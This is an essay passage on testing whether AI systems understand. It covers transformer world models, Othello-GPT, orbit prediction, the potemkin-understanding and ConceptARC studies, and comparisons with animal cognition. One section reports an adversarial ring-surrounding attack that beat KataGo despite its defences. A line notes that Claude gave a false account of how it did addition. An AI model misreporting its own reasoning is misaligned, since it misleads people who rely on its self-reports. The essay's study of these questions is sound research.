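Making legal moves is weaker evidence of a map than it seems. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time. They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the same moves should be possible from then on. The network trained on random journeys treated such routes alike only about half the time, and the one trained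 on shortest routes did so about a tenth of the time.

They also drew the map implied by the random-journey network's directions. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real street could fit the directions. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether random errors alone could explain this, the researchers took correct directions and randomly changed moves at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to the real Manhattan.

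Finally, the researchers forced the networks off their routes. At each move, there was a fixed chance that they would replace the network's choice with another legal move from which it could still reach the destination. In one version they picked the replacement at random, and in a harsher one they picked the legal move that the network rated lowest.

| Chance of a forced detour at each move | Shortest-route network, random detours | Shortest-route network, harsh detours | Random-journey network, random detours | Random-journey network, harsh detours |
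|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 66% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 51% |

The figures show the share of routes that were still valid. The training routes for the shortest-route network averaged about 40 moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, the chance of completing 40 moves without one is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Roughly a third of all journeys would therefore have included at least one detour, and roughly a third of all journeys failed. A single detour thus seems to have usually been enough to make this network fail.

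The network receives every forced move as part of its input, so in one respect its task is easier than a displaced bat's. It could keep track of its position by path integration, as a desert ant does. Yet the shortest-route network seems to have been worse than an ant at recovering from a detour, even though it could plan the shortest way across a city. The random-journey network did far better, and the obvious difference is that its training journeys constantly went the wrong way, while wrong turns were absent from the shortest-route network's training.

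### A good map, badly read

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, however, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-journey network. From the network's internal numbers, they could tell which intersection the taxi had reached, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. They could also usually predict the next intersection from the current one and a move.

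To check that the network used this map, the researchers changed its internal representation of the taxi's position from one intersection to another. Both intersections were one move from the destination, but in different directions. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that was correct from the new position. It never chose that move without the change, and it did so 8% of the time when they substituted a randomly chosen intersection.

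The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which represents the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to north or south, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the network still gave legal moves but seldom reached distant destinations.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network's directions implied an impossible city because it sometimes represents the taxi's position incorrectly. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a fairly small part of its internal space, so their representations overlap. After a long journey with the destination still far away, which was very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then choose a move that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. Most of these errors are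 harmless because intersections with the same legal moves have similar representations. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of long test journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

The impossible streets therefore show where the network lost track of its position, not what its inner map looks like. This may also explain why the random changes did less damage to the reconstructed map, since a driver who is wrong about where he is makes different mistakes from one who occasionally misreads a sign. Vafa and colleagues were right that the network was unreliable, but they inferred too much about its map from its directions. Biologists risk making the same mistake with animals such as Packard and McGaugh's rats, whose habits hid what they knew.

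The shortest-route network is a different case:

| Measure | Shortest-route network | Random-journey network |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections that researchers could reliably identify from its internal numbers | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Next intersections that researchers could correctly predict from its internal numbers | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when the taxi followed an altered goal compass | 25.8° | 18.1° |
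| Success in a severe detour test | 0.0% | 63.1% |

Like a young starling on its first migration, this network has a fairly good compass but hardly any map. The random-journey network in the table is larger, but a much narrower one with the same kind of training had almost as good an inner map and did even better on the detours, so the training journeys seem to matter more than size.

### Orbits without gravity

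In a 2025 study, Vafa and another group of colleagues asked whether a network that predicts the movements of planets has learned why they move. Isaac Newton's explanation was a force

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen before.

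The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. If it already represented masses and distances in Newton's way, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted those predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas didn't include distance, and in one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search produced Newton's law every time.

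This shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has anything like Newton's theory. It is weaker evidence that such networks can't learn the theory. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame how Vafa's team fed positions into the network. The team divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave every interval its own random code, so neighbouring positions had no more in common at first than distant ones. Training only partly corrected this, and a network that represents distance poorly has little chance of discovering a law about distance.

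Liu and colleagues made three changes. They used ordinary continuous coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how far back the network could look. The last change had the most interesting effect. With a long record of past positions, the network fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. With only the most recent positions, it came to represent forces. Newton's laws make this possible, because over a short time step Δt,

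next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. A network that is given only two positions can't fit an ellipse, so it needs the acceleration.

In Liu's simplified system, the sun's mass never changed, so the study couldn't show whether the network would also learn how force depends on mass. Two networks of the same general design still reached similar predictions by routes that match two stages in the history of physics, Kepler's and Newton's. David Freeborn ranks Newton's understanding of orbits above Kepler's, so on his account the network that took Newton's route understood more, although neither route is less human than the other.

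### Othello from a list of moves

Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues presented in 2023, is a more encouraging case. In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change several parts of the board, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. Li's network learned only from such lists, without the rules or a picture of the board, and it almost always produced legal moves. This was true even when the researchers removed all games with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, from its training.

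Li compared the network to a crow that hears two people outside a window calling out their moves and begins to call out legal moves itself. If someone found seeds on the crow's perch laid out like the current board, and rearranging them changed the crow's next call, it would be hard to argue that the crow was only imitating sounds. Li's team found a similar representation of the board inside the network. Their probes could read the state of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, and when they changed the colour of a disc in this representation, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

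At first only complicated probes worked, so the probes themselves may have been computing much of the answer. Nanda and other colleagues then found that very simple probes succeeded if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network had divided the board according to whose turn it was. Researchers who looked only for black and white could have concluded that it had no clear representation of the board. Packmor's warning about inclination and declination applies here too, since the system may not use the experimenter's categories.

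Beckmann and Queloz report that the network relies less on its board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules work when few squares are left. Vafa and colleagues retrained one of their own networks to draw the whole board. Its drawings often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves, so it had apparently kept little more of the board than it needed to choose a legal move. But the random-journey taxi network also grouped places with the same legal moves, and it had a detailed map as well, so such grouping doesn't prove that the details are missing.

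Li's group had trained one version of Othello-GPT on random games and another on championship games. The championship version chose moves based on squares all over the board, which Beckmann and Queloz connect with seeing how the parts of a system fit together. But when Vafa's team forced unexpected moves in the 2024 study, the championship version failed at once, while the random version kept playing almost perfectly. A model can evidently use information from the whole board without keeping an accurate record of it. As in Manhattan, training on expert behaviour gave worse results in unusual situations than training on random behaviour.

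### Chess lessons from a machine

Some AI systems play games far better than any person, so they may use ideas that people have yet to learn. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published an attempt to extract new chess concepts from it and teach them to people. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction in its internal numbers that separated them. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

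The researchers then gave four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves, then studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and finally tried a new set. All four did better on the new set. With only four players and no comparison group, some of the improvement could have come from practice. Still, the result suggests that people can learn to use at least some of AlphaZero's unusual concepts, even if nobody has a good name for them.

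KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, can lose to a much weaker player. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues reported that they had trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games, even though human amateurs could defeat that opponent. The opponent won by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. One member of the team, a good amateur, learned the method and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

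KataGo's network may check whether stones are safe by passing information from stone to stone along a chain. If the chain closes into a ring, the network may count the same free points more than once. If so, KataGo learned a rule that works for nearly all shapes but fails for rings. The researchers later tested three kinds of defence: training KataGo on examples of the trap, repeating rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the network with one of a different design. In a 2024 paper, they reported that new attacks still beat each defended program in most games.

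KataGo may still have understood Go despite this weakness. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition allows ridiculous answers if they are rare enough among the questions that come up, and rings of this kind seldom arise between good players. But by the same definition, KataGo no longer understands Go once opponents start aiming for rings. A person who had lost to the trap once or twice would probably see what was wrong and avoid it, whereas extensive retraining only moved KataGo's weakness elsewhere.

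### Several kinds of understanding in one system

Beckmann and Queloz try to fit findings like these into a theory. They start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections, and distinguish three kinds of it in language models:

1. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. Researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it strongly and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.
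2. Understanding of the state of the world connects things with facts about them, such as Michael Jordan with basketball. It can also follow changes, as Othello-GPT does when discs change colour.
3. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them. Their main example is the network that adds by rotation.

The example of principled understanding is narrower than the name suggests. The network has a rule that covers every sum on a loop of 113 numbers, but it would need retraining for a loop of 112. A child who understands clocks could adapt after one sentence of explanation. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge this limit by calling such understanding "crystallized", in contrast to the "fluid" ability to find a new principle during use. They said that language models were usually worse than people at finding new principles, and cited the ARC-AGI visual puzzles.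 That evidence has dated quickly, as the ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026) reported in "Claude Opus 5" that this model scored 97.5% on the original version.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that models keep poor mechanisms when they acquire good ones and run both side by side, in a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one path starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport a more likely answer, while another starts from his name and makes basketball more likely. Other researchers separated the parts of a model that serve many tasks from the parts that serve only a few. When they removed the more specialised parts, the model became worse at reciting text and recalling facts but kept most of its logical reasoning.

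A model may also have a good mechanism but use a worse one. Language models contain a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument, but they are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises sound absurd, as in "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions." People make the same kind of mistake, and Beckmann and Queloz accept that human thinking also relies on short cuts. But they think people, unlike models, can notice a short cut, override it, and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They conclude that models have forms of understanding that are genuine but alien. A model's success across many questions gives less reason to trust it on the next one, because nobody can tell from the answers which mechanism produced them.

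This seems right about trust, but it is a less clear reason to think that the model understands less. If a model's logic circuit works correctly and another circuit then overrides it, we could say that the model understands the argument but answers badly, as we might say of a student who panics. The comparison is weaker if the logic circuit rarely determines the answer.

### A bag of map pieces

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2025), in *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”*, suggests what such a mixture might lack. He imagines photographing many small parts of a world map, putting the pictures in a bag and forgetting the original. A person who found the bag would try to fit the pictures together into one map. He suggests that a language model just has the pictures. It can connect three or four of them to answer a question, but it would never check the whole for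 signs that the continents had once been joined, or detect if the pictures couldn't all belong to one map.

Parts that seem correct on their own can contradict each other. Any two of the statements "Anna lives north of Ben", "Ben lives north of Carl" and "Carl lives north of Anna" can be true, but not all three. Wentworth sees this fault in mathematical proofs by language models, which may define a symbol one way and later use it as if it meant something else. He argues that someone writing a proof from a single mental picture wouldn't do this, so the inconsistency is strong evidence that the model has no such picture.

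The planetary network fits his description well, because it behaved as if each sample of solar systems had its own law of gravity. But the random-journey taxi network is a counterexample to the inference. Its directions contradicted one another so badly that they implied an impossible city, but the network had one accurate map and lost track of its position on it. An inconsistent proof could have a similar cause. Addition raises a different problem for the argument, because Claude's separate estimates of size and last digit give the right sum without any single picture of the calculation. Whether a system needs one coherent picture depends on what it is supposed to understand. A traveller facing closed roads needs to know how the streets connect, while someone adding 36 and 59 may need little more than the answer and a way to check it.

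Wentworth says he holds these views when he is in a sceptical mood. He admits that larger models seem to fit bigger pieces together. He replies that people notice and repair inconsistencies as they go, without needing a larger brain, but says he isn't very confident of that.

Several readers thought Wentworth was too generous to people. One had played a strategy game for dozens of hours before realising that two of his assumptions about it contradicted each other. Another pointed out that millions of people had looked at good maps of the world without thinking of continental drift. Nearly all of William Warren's volunteers noticed nothing odd about an impossible maze, which supports these readers. Wentworth could answer that people can find such contradictions when they have a reason to look, and that this ability is what matters. One reader proposed testing models for it by mixing up the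 sentences of two proofs that use the same symbols and asking the model to put both back together. A model that had only learned what a plausible line of proof looks like should find this much harder than writing the next line.

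## Which tests are fair to a system unlike us?

Asking a language model to separate two mixed-together proofs would test for a weakness that somebody already suspected. But most of the tests that models take, such as school and medical licensing exams, are meant for people. These tests leave out abilities that every human candidate has. A driving examiner, for example, doesn't check whether a learner can tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. This is harmless when the candidates are human, but a self-driving car might pass the same test without that ability.

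### Three questions and five misunderstandings

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this assumption precise. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts possible examples into valid and invalid ones. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Nobody could compare f with f* on every example, but people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. An examiner can therefore choose a few questions that catch all of them. The paper calls the smallest such group of questions a keystone set, S:

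if f is a human interpretation, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Suppose pupils misunderstand primes in just four ways, and a teacher asks whether 1, 2 and 9 are prime.

| Interpretation | Is 1 prime? | Is 2 prime? | Is 9 prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes | No |
| Pupil who also counts 1 | **Yes** | Yes | No |
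| Pupil who leaves out all even numbers | No | **No** | No |
| Pupil who counts every odd number and no even ones | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |
| Pupil who counts 2 and every odd number above 1 | No | Yes | **Yes** |
| Machine that counts every number except perfect squares | No | Yes | No |

Each mistaken pupil gets at least one answer wrong (in bold), so a pupil who gets all three right must have the correct interpretation. The machine also gets all three right, because 1 and 9 are perfect squares and 2 isn't, but it would say that 6 is prime. Asking about 6 would expose the machine's mistake. But all four mistaken pupils would answer that question correctly, so a teacher who had only taught pupils would have no reason to ask it.

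Mancoridis and colleagues call the machine's condition "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A human test is safe to use on machines only if machines can't misunderstand in ways that people don't. The argument doesn't require machines to use human methods, since a machine that identified every prime by some unfamiliar procedure would have the correct interpretation. The definition places no conditions on method, so a large enough lookup table would also satisfy it.

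### Models that can define a concept but not use it

The researchers looked for potemkins in real models by using definitions as keystones, since we expect someone who can define a haiku to be able to recognise one. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted each concept, produce their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. Economics students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled Reddit posts for signs of bias.

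The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even when their definition was correct, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of the editing tasks. When judging examples, they were wrong about 27.5% of the time. The published failure rate for judging is 0.55 because it is scaled so that guessing between two answers, which is wrong half the time, scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, produced words that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

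Mancoridis and colleagues take such cases as evidence that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. They tested this by asking each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking in a separate query whether the result fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time, even though it had failed 39% of the tasks that asked for an example, so it seems to have misunderstood some concepts fairly consistently.

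A definition is a weak keystone even for people, because many students memorize definitions they can't apply. The researchers considered this objection and also required models to judge several examples correctly before counting the keystone as passed. This helped only modestly. However, they then tested whether a model could answer ten further questions correctly, which is a demanding standard. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

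The tasks might also be too hard for people. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that they think no human who understood the concept would make. This is plausible for a missing rhyme, but less so for a judgement about bias in a Reddit post, and they don't report how often people fail the same tasks. Their results are good evidence that these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, could define a concept correctly and still misuse it. We can only guess how much better people would have done.

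### The horse and the coloured grids

A system can also pass because the test contains a clue that the examiner hasn't noticed. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof, and seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognise playing cards. Some observers suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans also succeeded when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine.

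The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what Hans could see. Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been using slight changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping, and Pfungst couldn't suppress these changes in his own face even when he tried. Sending the trainer away had ruled out fraud, but other questioners gave the same clue without meaning to. Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, and remarks that reading faces is a much more useful skill for a horse than arithmetic.

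Mitchell also worked on a study that looked for similar clues in ARC, a well-known AI test. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set of puzzles built around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside". Models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

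In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 of these puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. They judged whether each rule captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended. The table gives their results for models that received the puzzles as digits and could run Python code. The human results come from an earlier study, in which people worked from pictures.

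| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule, among correct grids | Unintended or incorrect rule | Unclassified rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 7% | 19% |

The correct rule in one puzzle was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. Its rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The digits were arbitrary, and a person looking at colours would never have seen them.

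People solved between 54% and 68% of all the puzzles in the intended way, depending on how many of the unclassified answers expressed the intended rule. The figure for o3 is 55%. People's true figure is probably well above 54%, since some of the unclassified answers were just unclear or missing, but the size of their lead over o3 is uncertain.

Some unintended rules also count against a model more than others. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini treated an empty cell as outside if other empty cells connected it to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues list this among the models' shortcuts, but a mathematician might define "outside" in much the same way, and the rule works for any closed shape. Calling this a failure to understand would be close to mechanistic chauvinism. A rule that depends on colour codes is much worse, because it can fail when someone changes the codes.

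The team tried such a change in a preliminary test of a later model, GPT-5.2. When they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", its accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from about 79% to about 65%. This suggests that the model relied partly on the digits, though it may also have had less practice reading grids of punctuation marks.

A model doesn't always use the rule it states, as when Claude gave a false account of how it did addition. But Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid the model produced in over 90% of the cases they checked. The stated rules are therefore a reasonable guide to what went wrong, though they don't prove how the model reached its answer.

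When the models received the puzzles as pictures, their scores fell sharply. Even with Python, o3 got 29% of the grids right, and Gemini and Claude got 7% or less. But o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, Gemini for 24% and Claude for 14%. The models often found the rule but failed to apply it correctly, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid. Someone who looked only at the finished grids would have underestimated them.

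### Failures with another cause

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factors" for causes of failure other than a lack of the ability being tested. An animal looking in a mirror may ignore a mark on its body because it doesn't care about the mark, not because it fails to recognise itself. In language models, the cause may be an extra demand in the task, too little computation, or interference from another process in the network, as when memorised sums masked the rotation method for adding.

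Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank measured the extra demand that answering questions adds to a test of grammar. A researcher can ask a model which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or she can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two. The second method often gave better results, presumably because answering questions about grammar takes more than a sense of what is grammatical. Many fluent speakers, for example, can't explain what a subject is.

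An experimental model built by Jonas Geiping and colleagues shows how too little computation can affect a test result. The model can repeat an internal calculation as many times as researchers allow before it answers. In one question, it had to fill in the missing word in a story about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who had to buy larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions its leading answer was "jars", and after more it was "glow sticks". A researcher who stopped it early would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

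Unequal preparation can reverse the result of a comparison between people and machines. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The sailors that the captain of the ships trusts are asleep". "Trusts" has to agree with "captain", and "are" with "sailors", despite the nouns in between. On the harder sentences, people did better than language models. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When he put a few examples before each question, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The models may have learned something from the examples, as the people may have from their training.

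A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings. If "abc" changes to "abd", for instance, "pqr" should change to "pqs". Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave such problems to people and to GPT models with a rearranged alphabet. Suppose that "e" and "m" have swapped places, so that the alphabet begins

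a b c d m f g h i j k l e n

In an alphabet where "e" follows "l", if "fgh" changes to "fgi", then "jkl" should change to "jke". People did about as well with this alphabet as with the normal one, but the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb's team replied that the altered problems require counting along an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly. People also have to find their place in the list, but they can easily look back at it. Asking a model just to name the next letter would help separate the two explanations, although some of the analogies involve moving two letters along, which takes more counting.

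This defence needs evidence, since a supporter could blame almost any failure on some extra difficulty. The best evidence is that performance recovers once the researcher removes the difficulty, as it did in both grammar studies. Webb's team similarly reported that GPT-4 could solve the altered problems when it could write and run code. The tool only counted, which weakens the objection that the system was now a model with a tool that did part of the work. We wouldn't say that a student lacked a talent for analogy because she used a pencil to keep her place.

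### The imaginary person who never makes a mistake

The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls another unfair comparison "anthropofabulation", which means judging other systems by a human standard while exaggerating how well people meet it. Morgan's canon guards against overestimating animals but not against overestimating people. In a 2013 article, Buckner proposed balancing the canon with David Hume's principle that an explanation of a mental operation found in both people and animals should apply to both.

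He has since made the same complaint about machines. A child who picks up a cup and turns it round sees it from many angles, so one cup gives her far more than one example. Critics overlook this when they say, as they often do, that a child can learn to recognise a cup from one or two examples while a network needs thousands.

Real people can fall far short of the ideal. They solved 73% of the puzzles in ConceptARC, which were meant to be easy for humans, and averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of the original ARC. If we required a perfect score, we would have to say that most people can't reason abstractly. The potemkin study is open to the same criticism, because it compares the models' actual answers with the answers its researchers expected from people who understand a concept.

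### Lessons from infants and crows

Babies can't explain their answers either, and Mitchell recommends that AI researchers borrow methods from the people who study them. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. In one scene a second shape pushed it up, and in another a third shape pushed it down. When offered the two pushers, nearly all the infants reached for the helper, which suggested that babies prefer those who help others.

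In 2012 another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants preferred the character from that scene instead. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the infants chose the two characters equally often. The first team replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says this kind of repeated challenge is common in research on infants and rare in AI, where conferences tend to dismiss such work as lacking novelty.

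She recommends that researchers watch for their own habit of seeing human traits in other things, and design control experiments for every other explanation they can think of. They should vary the test items, look for the mechanism behind a success, and separate performance from competence. They should also study the errors and publish results that disappoint them. She illustrates the difference between performance and competence with Jean Piaget's finding that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy under a cloth. Piaget concluded that they don't understand that the toy still exists. Later researchers suggested that the babies may forget about it, or may not yet be able to coordinate the movements needed to get it.

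Even with better experiments, researchers still have to decide how to describe a mixed result. Tobias Starzak and Russell Gray (2021) complain that research on animals swings between "romantics", who see humanlike causal understanding, and "killjoys", who see none. They propose profiling an animal's causal understanding along three dimensions. The first is the range of sources from which it can learn about causes, such as its own actions, the actions of others, and events that nobody brought about. The second is how well it integrates what it learns from these sources. The third is how explicit the information is, or roughly how far the animal can use it outside the behaviour in which it was learned.

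New Caledonian crows show why a profile is useful. They can learn to drop stones into a tube of water to raise floating food within reach. In a 2014 study that Gray co-wrote, they preferred tubes of water to tubes of sand and sinking objects to floating ones, but they failed when success depended on the width of the tube or on a hidden connection between two tubes. A romantic could cite the successes and a killjoy the failures. Under Starzak and Gray's approach, researchers would next ask what information the crows used and what else they could do with it.

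### Should we expect uneven abilities?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we should expect mixed results of this kind from AI. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. AI is "strange" because its architecture and history differ from ours, so it will probably combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

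They also deny that there is a neutral way to add up such abilities. Suppose one system scores 90 on sums and 40 on poems, and another scores 60 on both. If the two tasks count equally, the first system wins 65 to 60. If poems count for 70% of the total, it loses 55 to 60. With thousands of tasks and no natural weights, a ranking depends heavily on what its maker values.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither a bizarre mistake on one task nor a high IQ score settles whether a system has general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude that they are stupid. This seems right about general intelligence, but it does less to defend a claim that a system understands a particular subject. A machine that classifies 6 as prime has misunderstood prime numbers, however well it writes poems. The view also risks explaining too much, because almost any mixture of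 successes and failures fits the prediction that abilities will be uneven. It would be more informative if it could predict which tasks a system will fail.

### A procedure, with two examples

Someone who wants to judge whether a system understands something could proceed as follows:

1. Say which system is meant to understand which target, and over what range of cases.
2. List the other ways in which it could succeed, including ways that no person would use. For each one, find a case where it would give the wrong answer.
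3. If the system fails, check that it had the information, preparation and time that it needed, and test any extra demand separately.
4. If people can take the same test, give it to them under the same conditions.
5. Study the errors. Where possible, change the system's inner states and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

One claim to test is that an Egyptian fruit bat understands where the fruit trees in its home range are. The tracking and displacement studies have largely ruled out old routes and path integration as explanations for how it finds them. Some bats were confused at first at the bottom of a crater, but this is weak evidence against the claim because they couldn't see any distant landmarks there. People can't take this test, and evidence from wild bats' behaviour alone can't satisfy the last step. The main remaining alternative is that the bats match what they see to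 remembered views. Researchers could test this by releasing bats where following the best match would lead them away from the tree. Until then, the claim is well supported, but not proved, for bats that can see far enough to work out where they are.

One AI example is the claim that Qwen3.5-27B, a freely downloadable 2026 model, understands the rules of ConceptARC puzzles. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 1,600 new puzzles, whose answers it is unlikely to have memorised. Each puzzle had ten test grids, which made it harder to pass with a rule that works only sometimes. The model solved 63% of the grids overall. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, so in about 70% it got some grids right and others wrong.

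Either a partly wrong rule or a correct rule applied carelessly could produce this pattern. It would help to ask the model to state its rule, or to give it the correct rule and see whether it then completes all ten grids. The paper gives no human results on these puzzles, so we don't know how many people would get all ten right. Even someone who knew every rule but made a mistake on 5% of the grids would get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

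Mondorf and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of puzzles are similar when the puzzles involve the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, even if the rules otherwise differ. At the layer where this was clearest, two puzzles with the same operation were closer together than two with different operations 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But they haven't yet shown that the model uses this information. They could test this by shifting its representation of a puzzle from "recolour" to "remove" and checking whether it starts removing objects, much as other researchers moved the taxi on a network's internal map. The evidence so far supports the claim that the model often finds a rule that works for some grids, but not that it reliably understands the puzzles. This conclusion applies only to this model, since the strongest models now solve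 nearly all the original ARC puzzles.
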